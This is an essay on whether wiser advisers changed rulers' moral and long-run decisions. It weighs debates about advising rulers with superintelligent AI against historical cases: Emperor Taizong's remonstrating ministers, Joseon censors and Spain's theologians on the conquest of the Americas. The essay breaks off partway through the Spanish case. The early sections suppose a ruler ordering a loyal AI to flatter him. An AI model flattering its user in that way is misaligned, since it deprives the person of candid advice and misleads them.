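# Did Better Advisers Improve Rulers' Moral and Long-Run Decisions? The Historical Evidence

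## What the historical record can and cannot test

Rulers have seldom decided alone. Emperors kept ministers, and kings kept confessors and theologians. Modern governments keep scientific advisers and legal offices, and they appoint temporary advisory commissions to study a question and recommend action. Many of these advisers knew more than the ruler they served, or reasoned better. Scholars of government have long asked how much difference they made. "Ruler" here means whoever has the final say on a decision, whether a monarch, a president, a minister, a legislature or the head of a company. "Uptake" means how far a ruler acts on advice. A ruler may adopt it in whole or in part, adopt it late, adopt it and then reverse course, or reject it.

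The question is hardest to answer for moral decisions and for long-run ones, whose main effects fall on people decades or more later. A general who ignores good scouts may lose the battle and so has good reason to listen next time, but when a ruler ignores good moral advice, the harm usually falls on other people, which gives the ruler less reason to change.

The prospect of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person, has renewed interest in the subject. Would heads of state decide more wisely if such systems advised them?

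### The dispute over well-advised rulers

Some people think that even a dictator, given good enough advice and enough time, would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill describe and reject this view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence. They state it cautiously, as the claim that a global dictatorship "could have a good chance" of a mostly great outcome, and they report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it. In *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar lists it among the more convoluted arguments that giving a handful of people unchecked power might be fine, along with the reply that a lone dictator might be eccentric or might never reflect at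 all.

Optimists argue that better advice could settle some moral disagreements, and they have a point, because much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an adviser who could establish the consequences would resolve their disagreement. Other disagreements rest on reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept both points and think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human.

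Seth Herd gives the fullest defence of the optimistic view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), which concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd thinks competition has made rulers cruel. Most monarchs and their families risked death if the monarch lost power, so monarchs took what they needed from their subjects to keep it. In Herd's view, a ruler with secure power and a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Such a ruler would still hear criticism, and Herd expects him to ask the AI whether his critics have a point. The AI would flatter him only if he told it to, and he would remember doing so. Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99%, but calls these guesses unreliable.

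Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection concerns motivation. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch, or she might go on helping the poor because that was what she cared about all along. Philosophers say that a person who would switch wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is best. Advice about what is best influences only people with that desire, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the desire is common. In their picture, people like various things, including their own power, and want more of them. They give the example of someone buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer may strongly suspect that, after countless years of honest reflection, they could no longer justify favouring the partner over a stranger, but few people would decide against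 the gift for that reason.

Learning the moral truth might not help either. People could avoid hearing it, as they avoid lectures on how much they owe to charity, or they could accept it without changing what they do, as some people agree that they should give but still don't. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) writes that people might not believe what an AI told them about ethics, and that those who did generally wouldn't care.

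Moorhouse and MacAskill write that today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, but don't ask whether their own values might be badly mistaken. This is the most important claim in their essay for a historical inquiry. They offer it as an analogy and cite no evidence for it, but because it is about how rulers behave, historical records can help test it.

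Herd doubts that those records settle much, because no past ruler's power was secure or absolute, and past advisers had strong motives to tell rulers what they already thought or wanted to hear. The objection is fair, since nothing in the life of an emperor or a president shows what a person would do after three centuries of perfect safety. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published in Forethought's newsletter, Tom Davidson agrees with Herd that a world leader with material abundance has less to gain from mistreating people, but adds that whoever seizes sole power is probably a worse person than average to begin with. We can't tell from history which of these would matter more, because no one has yet held power of that kind.

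The historical record can, however, test a more modest claim that Herd also relies on, which is that a ruler who hears candid and sound moral advice will tend to act on it. If that claim is right, past failures should have occurred mostly where advisers flattered the ruler or were mistaken. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, rulers will also have rejected sound, candid advice that they fully understood, whenever following it meant giving up something they wanted.

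Herd concedes part of the point in footnotes. Leaders tend to collect sycophants and drop people who raise painful questions, and Herd expects the same tendency to lead them to order their AI to flatter them. A reader of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate between Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, worried instead that a comfortable ruler may never ask for advice. This reader thought that moral growth tends to come from hardship, and that a ruler with endless entertainment has little reason to seek it. Herd answered that the ruler need not care about moral correctness. He need only tell the AI to make people's lives better, and most people wish others more good than ill. That answer implies that most rulers already have a good enough goal and lack only the skill to reach it.

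### Means and ends

A value-laden decision depends on what is right or worth having, as well as on what will happen. Deciding whether to flood a village to build a dam is value-laden, for example, however well engineers can predict whether the dam will hold.

An adviser can advise a ruler on means, by explaining how to reach a goal the ruler already has, or on ends, by arguing that the goal is wrong or should give way to another. Suppose a man wants to move his elderly mother into a care home and asks a friend, who is a nurse, which home to pick. If she compares the staffing and recommends one, she is advising him on means. If she tells him instead that his mother wants to stay in her own house and that he is arranging the move for his own convenience, she is giving him advice on ends that he didn't ask for and may not welcome.

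MacAskill made much the same distinction for AI in an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. When a user brings it an ethical dilemma, a wholly obedient system might try to work out what the user most wants at that moment, while a different system might help the user reflect on their values and reach a more enlightened view. MacAskill prefers the second, though he thinks it would be a mistake at present for an AI to announce that a particular moral theory is true.

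The distinction is hard to draw in practice. The nurse might tell the man that the move will probably make his mother's illness worse. That is a prediction, but it could change his goal if her health was what he wanted all along. An official who thinks a policy wicked has good reason to argue that it will fail, because the ruler is more likely to listen, so the practical objections in a file may have a moral motive. The distinction is still worth keeping, because Herd's dispute with Moorhouse and MacAskill is about what rulers do when advice goes against the goal itself. A government that follows its engineers' advice on dams already wants dams that hold, so its decision is not evidence on that question.

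### Five questions for any case

"Did the ruler listen?" runs several things together. Five narrower questions separate them.

1. Did the ruler seek the advice? Some advisers speak on request, some hold a post that obliges them to speak, and some turn up uninvited. A ruler who chooses the advisers has already chosen part of the answer.
2. Did the advisers give it candidly? They may have softened it, buried it in an annex or kept it to themselves.
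3. Was the advice good? Expertise does not guarantee this, and neither does agreement among experts. Several of the worst decisions in the cases that follow had expert backing.
4. Did the ruler adopt it? Partial and late adoption are common enough that a plain yes or no misleads.
5. Did the decision last? A successor may repeal a humane law, and officials a long way from the capital may never enforce it.

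An AI system that did not flatter would fix a lack of candour, and one that knew more and reasoned better would fix much bad advice. Herd's optimism rests largely on these two improvements. Neither would help a ruler who never asked for advice, or who understood it and rejected it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill guesses that societies are more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, inertia and bureaucratic restrictions. He would also rather see a president with advisers of moral character than one surrounded by "cronies and yes-men."

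High uptake is no virtue in itself. When the advice is bad, a stubborn ruler does less harm than an open-minded one.

### Obstacles to an answer

The biggest difficulty is that we cannot observe what the ruler would have decided without the advice. A king who frees prisoners the day after a bishop's sermon may have meant to free them anyway, and may have asked for the sermon. Historians can sometimes infer an adviser's influence from a change of plan. If a ruler announced a plan, an adviser objected, and the ruler dropped it within the week, the objection probably mattered. If the ruler and adviser agreed from the start, there is no such change from which to measure the adviser's influence.

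Advisers, or their pupils and colleagues, wrote a large share of the court histories, memoirs and minutes on which any such study depends. They had an interest in making the advice look wise and the adviser brave. Rulers also had reputations to protect, and one who wanted to be remembered as tolerant of criticism could make sure the records included some criticism of him.

People are also more likely to remember an official who resigned over rejected advice than a memorandum that a minister approved and carried out within days. A study of famous cases will therefore make rulers look more obstinate than they are, which is one reason to also count how often governments accept official recommendations.

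Counts have the opposite bias, though. Advisers who expect a refusal trim their advice before they give it. A commission that recommends only what it knows the minister will accept can achieve a perfect acceptance rate and change nothing. Appointing like-minded advisers has the same effect, even if none of them is timid. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the ruler is open to persuasion or that the advisers have stopped trying to change the ruler's mind. Drafts, diaries and private letters are the best evidence of trimming because they sometimes preserve what the adviser thought before submitting the official version, but they survive only for some cases.

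The last obstacle is moral, because judging whether a ruler rejected good advice requires a standard of what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against simply using present-day values, and they illustrate the problem with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Friends scattered along a beach at sunset each see the line of glints on the water pointing straight at them. History seems to lead up to modern values for a similar reason, since the people looking back got their values from that history. Moorhouse and MacAskill use family size to show how far moral verdicts can diverge. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might count the decline in family size over the past two centuries as an enormous loss. They estimate that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.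 An adviser who pressed for large families in 1900 would look far-sighted by that standard but reactionary by several others.

### The standard and the choice of cases

Each case therefore needs a stated standard for good advice, preferably the values the ruler professed at the time. A king who claimed to rule for the good of his subjects' souls can be held to that claim without applying present-day values. Where the ruler's professed values supported the harmful policy, the standard is instead the interests of the people who had to live with it. On matters of fact, advice is judged by what a careful adviser could have known then. Even with these standards, people still disagree about the atomic bombing of Japan, cannabis and research on human embryos. In such cases, the evidence can show whether a ruler listened to advice, but not whether the ruler should have.

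The seven cases are the Tang court in seventh-century China, the Spanish conquest of the Americas, compulsory sterilisation, nuclear weapons, a group of advisory commissions, climate change and the American interrogation memos of 2002. They were chosen because their records are full enough to answer most of the five questions, and because they cover a range of outcomes, including advice that rulers welcomed, advice they ignored and advice they followed into serious wrongdoing.

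The seven cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often rulers in general reject good advice. Well-documented cases tend to come from governments that kept written records, and to involve quarrels, which produce paperwork when quiet agreements may not. Five of the seven date from after 1900. A handful of such cases can still rule out sweeping claims. One ruler who understood sound moral advice and refused it is enough to show that understanding does not suffice, and one who gave up something valuable because of such advice is enough to show that it can work. Neither Herd nor Moorhouse and MacAskill claim anything that absolute, so the cases can only make one position more likely relative to the other, mainly by showing at which of the five questions things went wrong.

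## Emperor Taizong of Tang and the officials who criticised him, 626–649

In imperial China, part of an official's job was to tell the emperor when he was wrong. Historians call this formal moral criticism remonstrance. The emperor best known for encouraging it was Taizong, the second of the Tang dynasty, who reigned from 626 to 649. Later rulers across East Asia studied his reign as a model of good government. His advisers were learned and often blunt, and he repeatedly asked for their objections, so his court is a favourable place to look for advice that changed what a ruler did.

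Much of the evidence comes from the *Zhenguan zhengyao*, a collection of Taizong's exchanges with his ministers. The official Wu Jing compiled it about eighty years after the emperor's death, and it appeared in English in 2021 as *The Essentials of Governance*. Wu Jing had his own reasons for praising rulers who listen to advice, which limits how far we can trust his account.

### Who could criticise the emperor, and about what

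McMullen (2012), in *Memorials and Essays*, estimates that the Tang state had only 17,000 to 19,000 officials for 50 to 70 million people, which left emperors short of reliable news from the provinces. Remonstrance gave emperors the informants they needed outside the normal chain of command, and gave officials a way to reach the throne without going through their superiors. Confucian teaching also gave it a moral basis, since a loyal minister had a duty to correct his ruler, much as a son should gently correct his parents.

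In principle anyone could speak, and the state provided a drum outside the palace for commoners with a grievance, but McMullen judges that such channels never worked in practice. Every serving official had a general duty to report serious errors to the throne, and a few held posts specifically for this purpose. These posts ranked low but carried great prestige, and their holders stayed behind after large audiences for private discussion with the emperor and chief ministers. Bai Juyi, a ninth-century poet who held one of these posts, thought the low rank was deliberate, because a young man with few political ties and little status to lose could speak more freely. Critics either spoke at court or sent the emperor a confidential written submission, called a sealed memorial. After a famine or a great fire, the emperor might invite memorials from all his officials.

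Officials could safely criticise the emperor on some subjects. They objected to imperial hunting so often that McMullen finds it hard to believe they ran any risk by doing so, and the emperor responded almost as predictably, by giving the critic a present and declaring that this was true remonstrance. Extravagant palaces and court luxury were also traditional complaints. The upbringing of the crown prince was a more delicate subject, because the emperor and his officials competed to control it. Officials were in the greatest danger when they took sides in a court quarrel that had turned violent. Nobody proposed a different form of government. Critics appealed to the Confucian classics, which the emperor also professed to follow, so even at their boldest they were asking him to live up to standards he had already accepted.

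A critic's safety depended largely on the emperor's temper. Taizong compared an official who speaks up to a man walking towards a boiling cauldron or a drawn sword. According to the *Zhenguan zhengyao*, he executed, or came close to executing, five or six people outside the law. *The Big Cats Will Play* (McMullen 2013) reports that Taizong later regretted some of these killings, including that of a judicial official in 631.

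### What Taizong did with Wei Zheng's advice

Wei Zheng (580–643) was the most celebrated of Taizong's critics. He had served Taizong's brother, the crown prince, according to EBSCO's biography of the emperor. In 626 Taizong killed the crown prince and another brother and forced his father off the throne. Taizong nevertheless made Wei a counsellor of remonstrance and later a chief minister, and he credited Wei with more than two hundred pieces of advice.

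Palace building is the best test of how Taizong treated such advice, because he had set himself a standard by condemning the extravagance of the previous dynasty, the Sui, throughout his reign. The Sui had collapsed in 618 after exhausting its people with construction and war. Officials who told him to stop building were advising him partly about ends, since they were asking him to give up something he wanted for the sake of the people who had to do the work. Their advice was also about means, since they warned him that he could lose his throne as the Sui had.

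Taizong gave way at first. In 630 he ordered repairs to a hall in the old Sui palaces at Luoyang, but stopped the work when an official objected, saying it would do no harm to hold court in the open air. The next year another official talked him out of rebuilding the whole complex. Some time later he ordered a palace craftsman to rebuild it anyway. When the craftsman added ponds, artificial hills and lavish carving, Taizong lost his temper, had the additions torn down and dismissed him. McMullen finds signs that the rebuilding was carried out anyway, including a record of generous rewards for the craftsman in charge.

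In 634 an official from a county near Luoyang complained that this work burdened local people. Taizong was furious, but after Wei Zheng intervened he backed down, rewarded the man and reaffirmed the importance of criticism. Three years later a memorial stated that demands for forced labour east of Luoyang seemed no lighter than under the Sui, and Taizong called it slander until Wei calmed him. In both episodes Wei's clearest success was protecting another critic, which helped remonstrance survive but did little for the labourers.

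Wei had more effect on the policy later in 637, when a flood badly damaged Luoyang. He and a colleague, Cen Wenben, submitted memorials, and Taizong limited the palace repairs. Taizong also demolished one palace and part of another that he had built that year, and gave the materials to flood victims.

The strongest case of moral advice changing Taizong's mind is Wei Zheng's criticism of a tower in the palace park. Taizong had put it up after his empress died in 636, and from it he could see her tomb. Wei scorned the project and implied that Taizong was neglecting his father, whose own tomb was comparatively modest. The emperor wept and destroyed the tower. Wei had appealed to a son's duty, not to the risk of revolt or the expense, and Taizong gave up something that plainly meant a great deal to him. But Taizong had deposed his father, so he had a political interest in looking like a good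 son, and a tower was easier to give up than a palace or a war.

McMullen describes a more typical response, in which Taizong thanked the critic, rewarded him and ignored the criticism. He did this with one adviser who objected to the refurbishment of a summer palace. The practice encouraged officials to keep speaking up, and the emperor gave up very little.

After 640 Taizong built on a larger scale. One chronicle puts the number of people conscripted to build a new summer palace at 1.9 million, and another at over a million. When Taizong visited, he found it hot and full of poisonous snakes, so he dismissed the architect and had the palace dismantled. No record of a protest against it survives. In 647 he built two more palaces over the objections of Xu Hui, a young consort. The edict ordering the second described it as plain and built for the good of the people, but the finished complex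 was enormously expensive. McMullen thinks that Xu Jingzong, one of the emperor's scholar-officials, wrote the edict. If so, an adviser was by then writing moral justifications for the kind of project that advisers had once opposed.

Even Wei Zheng may have avoided telling Taizong things that would offend him. In 631 he completed a digest of political wisdom for the emperor, drawn from more than sixty older works. His extracts from the philosopher Mencius stressed compassion and the need to keep the people's loyalty, but they left out the doctrine that a ruler holds power by the approval of heaven and the people. They also left out Mencius's remark that the man who unites the empire should not be fond of killing. Both passages would have been awkward for Taizong, who had killed to gain the throne. But Wei may not have omitted them out of tact, since seventh-century scholars showed little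 interest in the more radical parts of Mencius.

### Did he listen less as he grew more secure?

McMullen counted the occasions in the *Zhenguan zhengyao* when Taizong addresses his attendant officials as a group. He found 86 in a reign of 23 years, or just under four a year. Nearly a quarter fall in the first two years of the reign period, only ten come after 642, and none come after 645. Some of the 86 may belong to the same episode. The count also excludes conversations with individuals, although McMullen says these follow the same pattern.

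These figures suggest a burst of discussion at the start, a long level stretch and then silence, rather than a steady decline. Ten addresses between 643 and 645 come to slightly more than three a year, close to the average for the whole reign. Taizong's impatience is only one possible reason for the final silence. Wei Zheng had died early in 643, the emperor spent much of 645 at war, and he was ailing by 647. In January 646 he also ordered a chief minister, Liu Ji, to kill himself over an alleged plan to seize power, which probably discouraged other officials from speaking.

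In 638 Wei Zheng told Taizong that the emperor had become less willing to hear dissent as he settled into supreme power. His criticism is better evidence of whether Taizong followed advice than a count of the meetings where he heard it, which cannot show what he did afterwards. The building record supports Wei Zheng, since Taizong made most of his concessions before 638 and undertook most of his grandest projects after it.

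Taizong's record fits poorly with Seth Herd's view that insecurity makes rulers cruel and that a secure ruler could be kind. Taizong listened best when he had recently usurped the throne and needed respectable scholars to support his rule, and he listened less as that need eased. Herd's caveat about past rulers does apply to him, though, because he still had a good deal to fear even late in his reign, when he deposed his own crown prince in 643 after a plot at court.

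### The Goguryeo campaign of 645

Goguryeo was a kingdom covering southern Manchuria and northern Korea. In 642 an official named Yŏn Kaesomun murdered its king, put the king's nephew on the throne and took control of the government. The dead king had been a nominal vassal of the Tang, and Taizong considered it his duty to avenge him. D'Haeseleer's *Tang Taizong in Korea* recounts that he tried diplomacy before attacking, partly to spare the people of Shandong the burden of a war. When diplomacy failed in early 644, he announced that he would lead an army in person. All but one of his advisers vehemently opposed his going, and he overruled them.

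Their advice was sound by the standards of the time. An earlier emperor, Yangdi of the Sui, had repeatedly attacked Goguryeo and failed, and historians counted those wars among the causes of his dynasty's fall. Two of Taizong's close advisers, Fang Xuanling and Chu Suiliang, opposed expansion by conquest more generally. They were editing an official history of the earlier Jin dynasty, which they presented to the throne in 644. D'Haeseleer reports the historian Michael Rogers's argument that the editors shaped its biography of Fu Jian, a fourth-century ruler, into a warning for Taizong.

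The army took several fortresses and won a large battle, then stalled before the walled town of Ansi. Tang troops spent two months raising an earth rampart against the wall, but it collapsed and the defenders captured it. With supplies short and winter approaching, Taizong lifted the siege in November 645 after four months. A blizzard killed many of his soldiers on the way home. He had gained ten fortresses and moved 70,000 people into Tang territory, but Yŏn Kaesomun remained in power, and Taizong considered himself beaten.

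Taizong went to war even though he knew the arguments against it. His advisers had told him at least four times that the ruler is a boat and the people are the water, which can carry a boat or overturn it. In 644, the year he prepared the invasion, he repeated this old metaphor in a lecture to his heir. In 645 he sacrificed in person to Bi Gan, a minister of antiquity whom a tyrant had murdered for speaking out. But Taizong also had a murdered vassal to avenge and a fine record as a general, and much of the advice concerned the danger to his person, which a soldier might discount.

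After the defeat, Taizong ordered a large supply fleet in 648 for another invasion. Fang Xuanling argued against military adventures in a memorial he wrote on his deathbed that year. Taizong died in 649 and left instructions for his heir to halt the preparations. Fang's plea may have influenced those instructions, but there is no proof that it did.

### How far to trust the story

Scholars date the *Zhenguan zhengyao* to 729, during the reign of Taizong's great-grandson Xuanzong. Xuanzong faced many of the same problems as Taizong, including extravagance at court, an unstable succession and the question of how much dissent to allow. Its compiler, Wu Jing, was a senior official and had good reason to show him a great ancestor who constantly consulted his ministers. Wu worked mainly from official chronicles, whose writers had the same interest. Xuanzong does not appear to have learned from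 the example. In 736 he dismissed a principled chief minister in favour of the autocratic Li Linfu. Li made critics report to the chief ministers before they could approach the throne, and banished one who resisted.

*Ordering Tang China* (Ngo 2024) describes other distortions in the record. Taizong spent most of his time in the inner palace, where he probably made some decisions with no recorder present. Chinese historians also wrote to teach moral lessons and tended to turn people into good or bad examples. Taizong cultivated his own reputation and told historians how to treat the incident that brought him to power. Ngo therefore relies mostly on anecdotes that appear in at least two sources. This helps to catch details added later, but it works less well against stories that court recorders had already embellished, because many of the surviving accounts go back to the same chronicles.

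The speeches are the least trustworthy part of the record, because officials turned the talk of Taizong, a northern soldier, into polished literary Chinese and may have invented some of the tears and gracious apologies. The palaces and the failed invasion would have been much harder to invent. The bias also ran mostly in Taizong's favour. Writers who wanted to show an emperor taking advice had no obvious motive to make up occasions when he refused it, and they sometimes left out embarrassing material. The *Zhenguan zhengyao*, for example, does not mention the summer palace with the snakes.

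Wei Zheng's complaint of 638 is harder to assess. Xuanzong had reigned for seventeen years by 729, and Wu Jing may have welcomed a story about an emperor who began well and then slackened. But McMullen reconstructed much of Taizong's later building programme from histories other than Wu Jing's book, and they show the same slide towards extravagance. The record therefore gives fairly good evidence that Taizong rejected sound advice he understood, but weaker evidence that criticism changed his mind as often as his admirers believed.

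### Persuasion at other courts

Taizong may have been unusual, but Hong and Chen (2024), in *Persuading the emperors*, looked for patterns across two thousand years of digitised Chinese dynastic histories. With help from historians of ancient China, they classified the arguments that people used on their superiors and checked whether the histories recorded success. Later dynasties tended to show more recorded success, with the Ming (1368–1644) as a notable exception. Analogies and appeals to good or bad omens were associated with failure, and both became rarer over time. Hong and Chen interpret this as cultural evolution, in which the kinds of argument that worked spread at the expense of those that did not. Wei Zheng's boat and water would count as an analogy, so his failure to restrain Taizong with it fits the pattern.

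Higher recorded success need not mean that later emperors were more open to moral criticism, since their advisers may have asked for less. This may have happened under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). *Corpse Admonition* (Chan 2017) describes the Yongzheng and Qianlong emperors, who ruled for most of the eighteenth century, as hostile to criticism of themselves. Yongzheng regarded the censors, the officials then responsible for remonstrance, as a limit on his power. He put them under his own and his ministers' leadership and had them report on the failings of their fellow officials instead of correcting his own. An emperor might be more willing to act on such reports than on criticism of himself.

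Punishing one critic could silence many others. In 1799 Hong Liangji, a minor official, wrote to the Jiaqing emperor demanding the punishment of a corrupt faction at court. The emperor exiled him, then pardoned him within months. Even so, according to an analysis that Chan cites, the censors, whose job was to speak out, said nothing about corrupt officials or political scandals for the next ten years.

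Korea's Joseon dynasty, founded in 1392, gave its critics a stronger position. Its chief theorist, Jeong Do-jeon, reasoned that inheritance produces both foolish and wise kings, so a state needs ministers who can correct either kind. The censorate, a body typically made up of young Confucian scholars, had authority to examine the public and private conduct of every official and of the king. According to *Government by Remonstrance*, a chapter in a book about the first Joseon king, Taejo, he once noticed an adviser growing afraid to speak, gathered his officials and promised not to punish anyone for giving bad advice. He often changed his mind after policy debates.

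He was less receptive to criticism of his own pleasures. The censors objected year after year to his falconry, late-night music and trips to hot springs. He sometimes issued a temporary ban and then went back to his old habits, until one censor told him that he accepted their advice "only in name." On a journey to the springs near the end of his reign, he lost patience and ordered the censors who had followed him to go home. When he returned, they presented charges against several officials for offences such as dodging salt taxes and using too many horses on a journey. Taejo exiled or demoted the accused at once, though he soon forgave the official accused of using too many horses, who had once brought him some beautiful peonies.

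## The Spanish crown and its theologians on the conquest of the Americas, 1511–1573

Taizong's critics held their posts because Chinese tradition gave officials a duty to correct the emperor. Spain's rulers took the less usual step of asking theologians whether the crown's conduct in the Americas was just. They sat in on some of the discussions and turned part of the advice into law. But when the theologians began to question the crown's right to rule there at all, the king ordered them to stop.

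### What the crown stood to lose

Much of the dispute concerned the encomienda, a royal grant that entitled a colonist to goods and labour from the Indigenous people of a particular place. In return, the colonist, called an encomendero, had to protect them and have them taught Christianity. He did not own them, and the crown restricted his power to sell the grant, move the workers elsewhere or leave them to his heirs. Yeager explains in *Encomienda or Slavery* (1995) that these restrictions distinguished the encomienda from slavery. They may have made little difference to workers forced to dig for gold under threat of beatings.

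The crown's claim to the Americas rested largely on a papal grant of 1493, which made the Spanish monarchs responsible for converting the inhabitants. If colonists worked those people to death, the crown was failing at the task that justified its presence, and Spanish kings expected to answer to God for that failure.

Their income was at stake too. According to World History Encyclopedia, the crown took 20% of the wealth that the leader of a conquest acquired, and he could keep the rest. Charles V, king of Castile from 1516 and elected Holy Roman Emperor in 1519, used American gold to support his other kingdoms. The encomienda also gave him an unpaid garrison, because it turned an invading army into settlers who lived off the surrounding population and could fight when needed. A king who abolished it risked losing the colonies and their revenue.

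The crown said repeatedly that it wanted to convert its new subjects and keep them alive. By that standard, advice to end enslavement and deadly forced labour was good.

### The sermon of 1511 and the Laws of Burgos

The first important critics spoke uninvited. In Advent 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar, preached to the colonists of Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. His fellow friars had collected testimony about conditions in the gold mines and helped him prepare the sermon, and they all signed the text to show that he spoke for the whole community. Montesinos asked the colonists by what authority they had made war on people living peacefully in their own land.

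King Ferdinand, Charles's grandfather, took the question to a group of theologians and jurists, and on 27 December 1512 the crown issued the Laws of Burgos. In the preamble, which Tarpeia's *The Laws of Burgos* gives in English, the crown said the monarchs had always wished to bring the island's people to the Catholic faith and admitted that earlier measures had not been enough. The laws set rest periods for miners, kept women in later pregnancy out of the mines and forbade colonists to beat their workers. But they left the encomienda in place, so colonists kept the right to these people's labour that Montesinos had questioned.

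### Las Casas and the import of enslaved Africans

Bartolomé de las Casas became the best known of the critics. He had been a colonist and an encomendero, and took part in the violent invasion of Cuba in 1513 before turning against the system. Origins' *Bartolomé de las Casas and 500 Years of Racial Injustice* dates his petitions to the crown from May 1515 until his death in 1566. He quickly won the support of the two cardinals who were then Spain's principal ministers.

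One of Las Casas's first recommendations was a terrible mistake. In 1516 he proposed that the king replace Indigenous miners with Black or other slaves, twenty to each community, and promised him more gold from them than from twice as many Indigenous workers. Mendez Alonzo (2015), in *From Slave Driver to Abolitionist*, finds no racial criterion in the proposal and no philosophical defence of slavery. Las Casas wanted to save the peoples of the Caribbean from extinction without ruining the colonists. Like most educated Spaniards of his time, he accepted that captives in a just war could lawfully be enslaved, and he assumed that the Africans on sale in Castile were such captives.

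In his own account, translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, Las Casas writes that some colonists promised to free their Indigenous workers if he got them permission to import a dozen Africans. He obtained the king's consent, and the royal council decided to license the import of 4,000, to be divided among Hispaniola, Puerto Rico, Cuba and Jamaica. Many more licences followed. By the time he wrote, Las Casas believed that ships had carried more than 30,000 enslaved Africans to Hispaniola and over 100,000 to the Americas in total. Each water-powered sugar mill needed at least eighty workers, and the king's revenue rose with the number of mills. Las Casas added that the Indigenous workers were never freed.

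The crown adopted the profitable part of Las Casas's advice, the licences, but failed to release the workers, which was his reason for giving the advice. A more cautious adviser might have asked for the workers' release before the licences, though Las Casas had little power to insist on either.

Las Casas came to think that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving Indigenous peoples. He learned from Portuguese chronicles of West Africa that the traders raided for captives without just cause, and he saw that Spanish demand was encouraging more raids and wars. He feared that his ignorance and good intentions would not excuse him before God. It is uncertain when he changed his mind. The University of Minnesota's *Bartolome de las Casas' changing view on slavery* quotes a translation in which he "soon repented", but Mendez Alonzo finds that he was still asking for slaves in 1531, when he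 suggested 500 or 600 for each island, and that he last asked for them in 1542.

How much Las Casas's advice mattered is also uncertain. Colonists had held enslaved Africans in the Americas since 1501 and were already asking for more. A group of Hieronymite friars made a similar recommendation in 1517. The trade would very probably have grown without Las Casas, but he gave it his support at a time when the court regarded him as a defender of the oppressed.

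### Vitoria's lectures and the order of 1539

Charles at first disagreed with the friars about slavery. In 1525, with the agreement of his Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies, he authorised the enslavement of Indigenous people, as Hubeñak recounts in *El fraile y el emperador* (2007). In 1537 Pope Paul III declared them free and threatened to excommunicate anyone who enslaved them. Charles objected, and the following year the pope annulled the order that contained the threat.

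Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who held the senior chair of theology at the University of Salamanca, made the most searching examination of the conquest. He rejected the usual justifications for Spanish rule in an annual public lecture. Castilla Urbano (2020), in *The Salamanca School on Slavery*, dates it to about 1 January 1539. Vitoria argued that the emperor was not lord of the whole world, so he had no claim on lands outside his empire. The pope had no worldly power over unbelievers and could not give their countries away. Discovery gave Spain no title either, because the inhabitants already owned the land, and they were not the "slaves by nature" whom Aristotle had described.

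Vitoria then set out grounds that might justify Spanish rule. He argued that travellers and merchants of any nation had a right to enter other countries peacefully, and that Christians had a right to preach. If local rulers obstructed missionaries, Spaniards should first reason with them, but could then preach against their will and even go to war. Spaniards could also fight on behalf of an ally and share the gains, as Hernán Cortés had done with the people of Tlaxcala in Mexico. Vitoria wanted them to do as little harm as possible, but his argument allowed Spaniards to treat being kept out as an offence against them. This gave the crown new arguments to replace the ones he had rejected.

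In the lecture Vitoria complained that officials had never invited him to a council on the subject. On 31 January Charles wrote to him for advice. The bishop of Mexico had raised doubts about how missionaries were instructing and converting people, and the king wanted theologians to settle them to relieve his conscience. He asked Vitoria to send the Council of the Indies any points that concerned government rather than learning. In April Charles asked him to choose up to twelve learned priests for Mexico.

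Vitoria gave a second lecture on the subject in June. On 10 November, shortly before leaving for Flanders, Charles wrote to the prior of Vitoria's convent because he had heard that some of its teachers were discussing his right to the Americas in sermons and lectures. He told the prior to question them under oath about when, where and before whom they had spoken, and to hand over every copy of what they had written. He also forbade them to discuss the matter, preach on it or print anything about it without his permission. Charles named no one, but Vitoria was the most prominent man he could have meant.

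Charles went on consulting Vitoria. In March 1541 the government asked whether missionaries should baptise adults who had not learned what baptism meant, a practice Las Casas opposed. Vitoria and seven colleagues replied in July that converts needed proper instruction first. The king, then, welcomed theologians' advice on converting the Indigenous people of the Americas, but would not let the same men publicly question his right to rule them.

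Vitoria never lectured on the conquest again. He was seriously ill by then, so obedience may not have been the only reason. He knew the danger of criticizing the conquest. In a private letter of disputed date, he complained that anyone who condemned the conquerors of Peru too harshly would be accused of doubting the pope and condemning the emperor. But the order did not silence everyone. Bartolomé Carranza lectured on the rights of unbelievers in Valladolid in 1540, and Melchor Cano lectured on Spain's title to the Americas at Alcalá in 1546.

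### The New Laws and the revolt in Peru

Las Casas reached Charles early in 1542, with a letter of recommendation from the bishop of Mexico. The Castilian parliament also petitioned the king to stop the cruelties, which were depopulating the land. Charles summoned a special council, presided over part of its work, and issued the New Laws in November.

The New Laws went far beyond the Laws of Burgos. According to the English text in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, no one could enslave an Indigenous person for any reason, including rebellion. Courts had to free existing Indigenous slaves quickly unless the owner could prove a lawful title, and pay someone to argue the slaves' case. Royal officials, bishops and monasteries had to surrender their encomiendas at once. Charles did not free the African slaves, but he ordered the pearl fisheries to close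 if there was no way to prevent the deaths of the Indigenous and African slaves who worked there, because he valued their lives above the profit.

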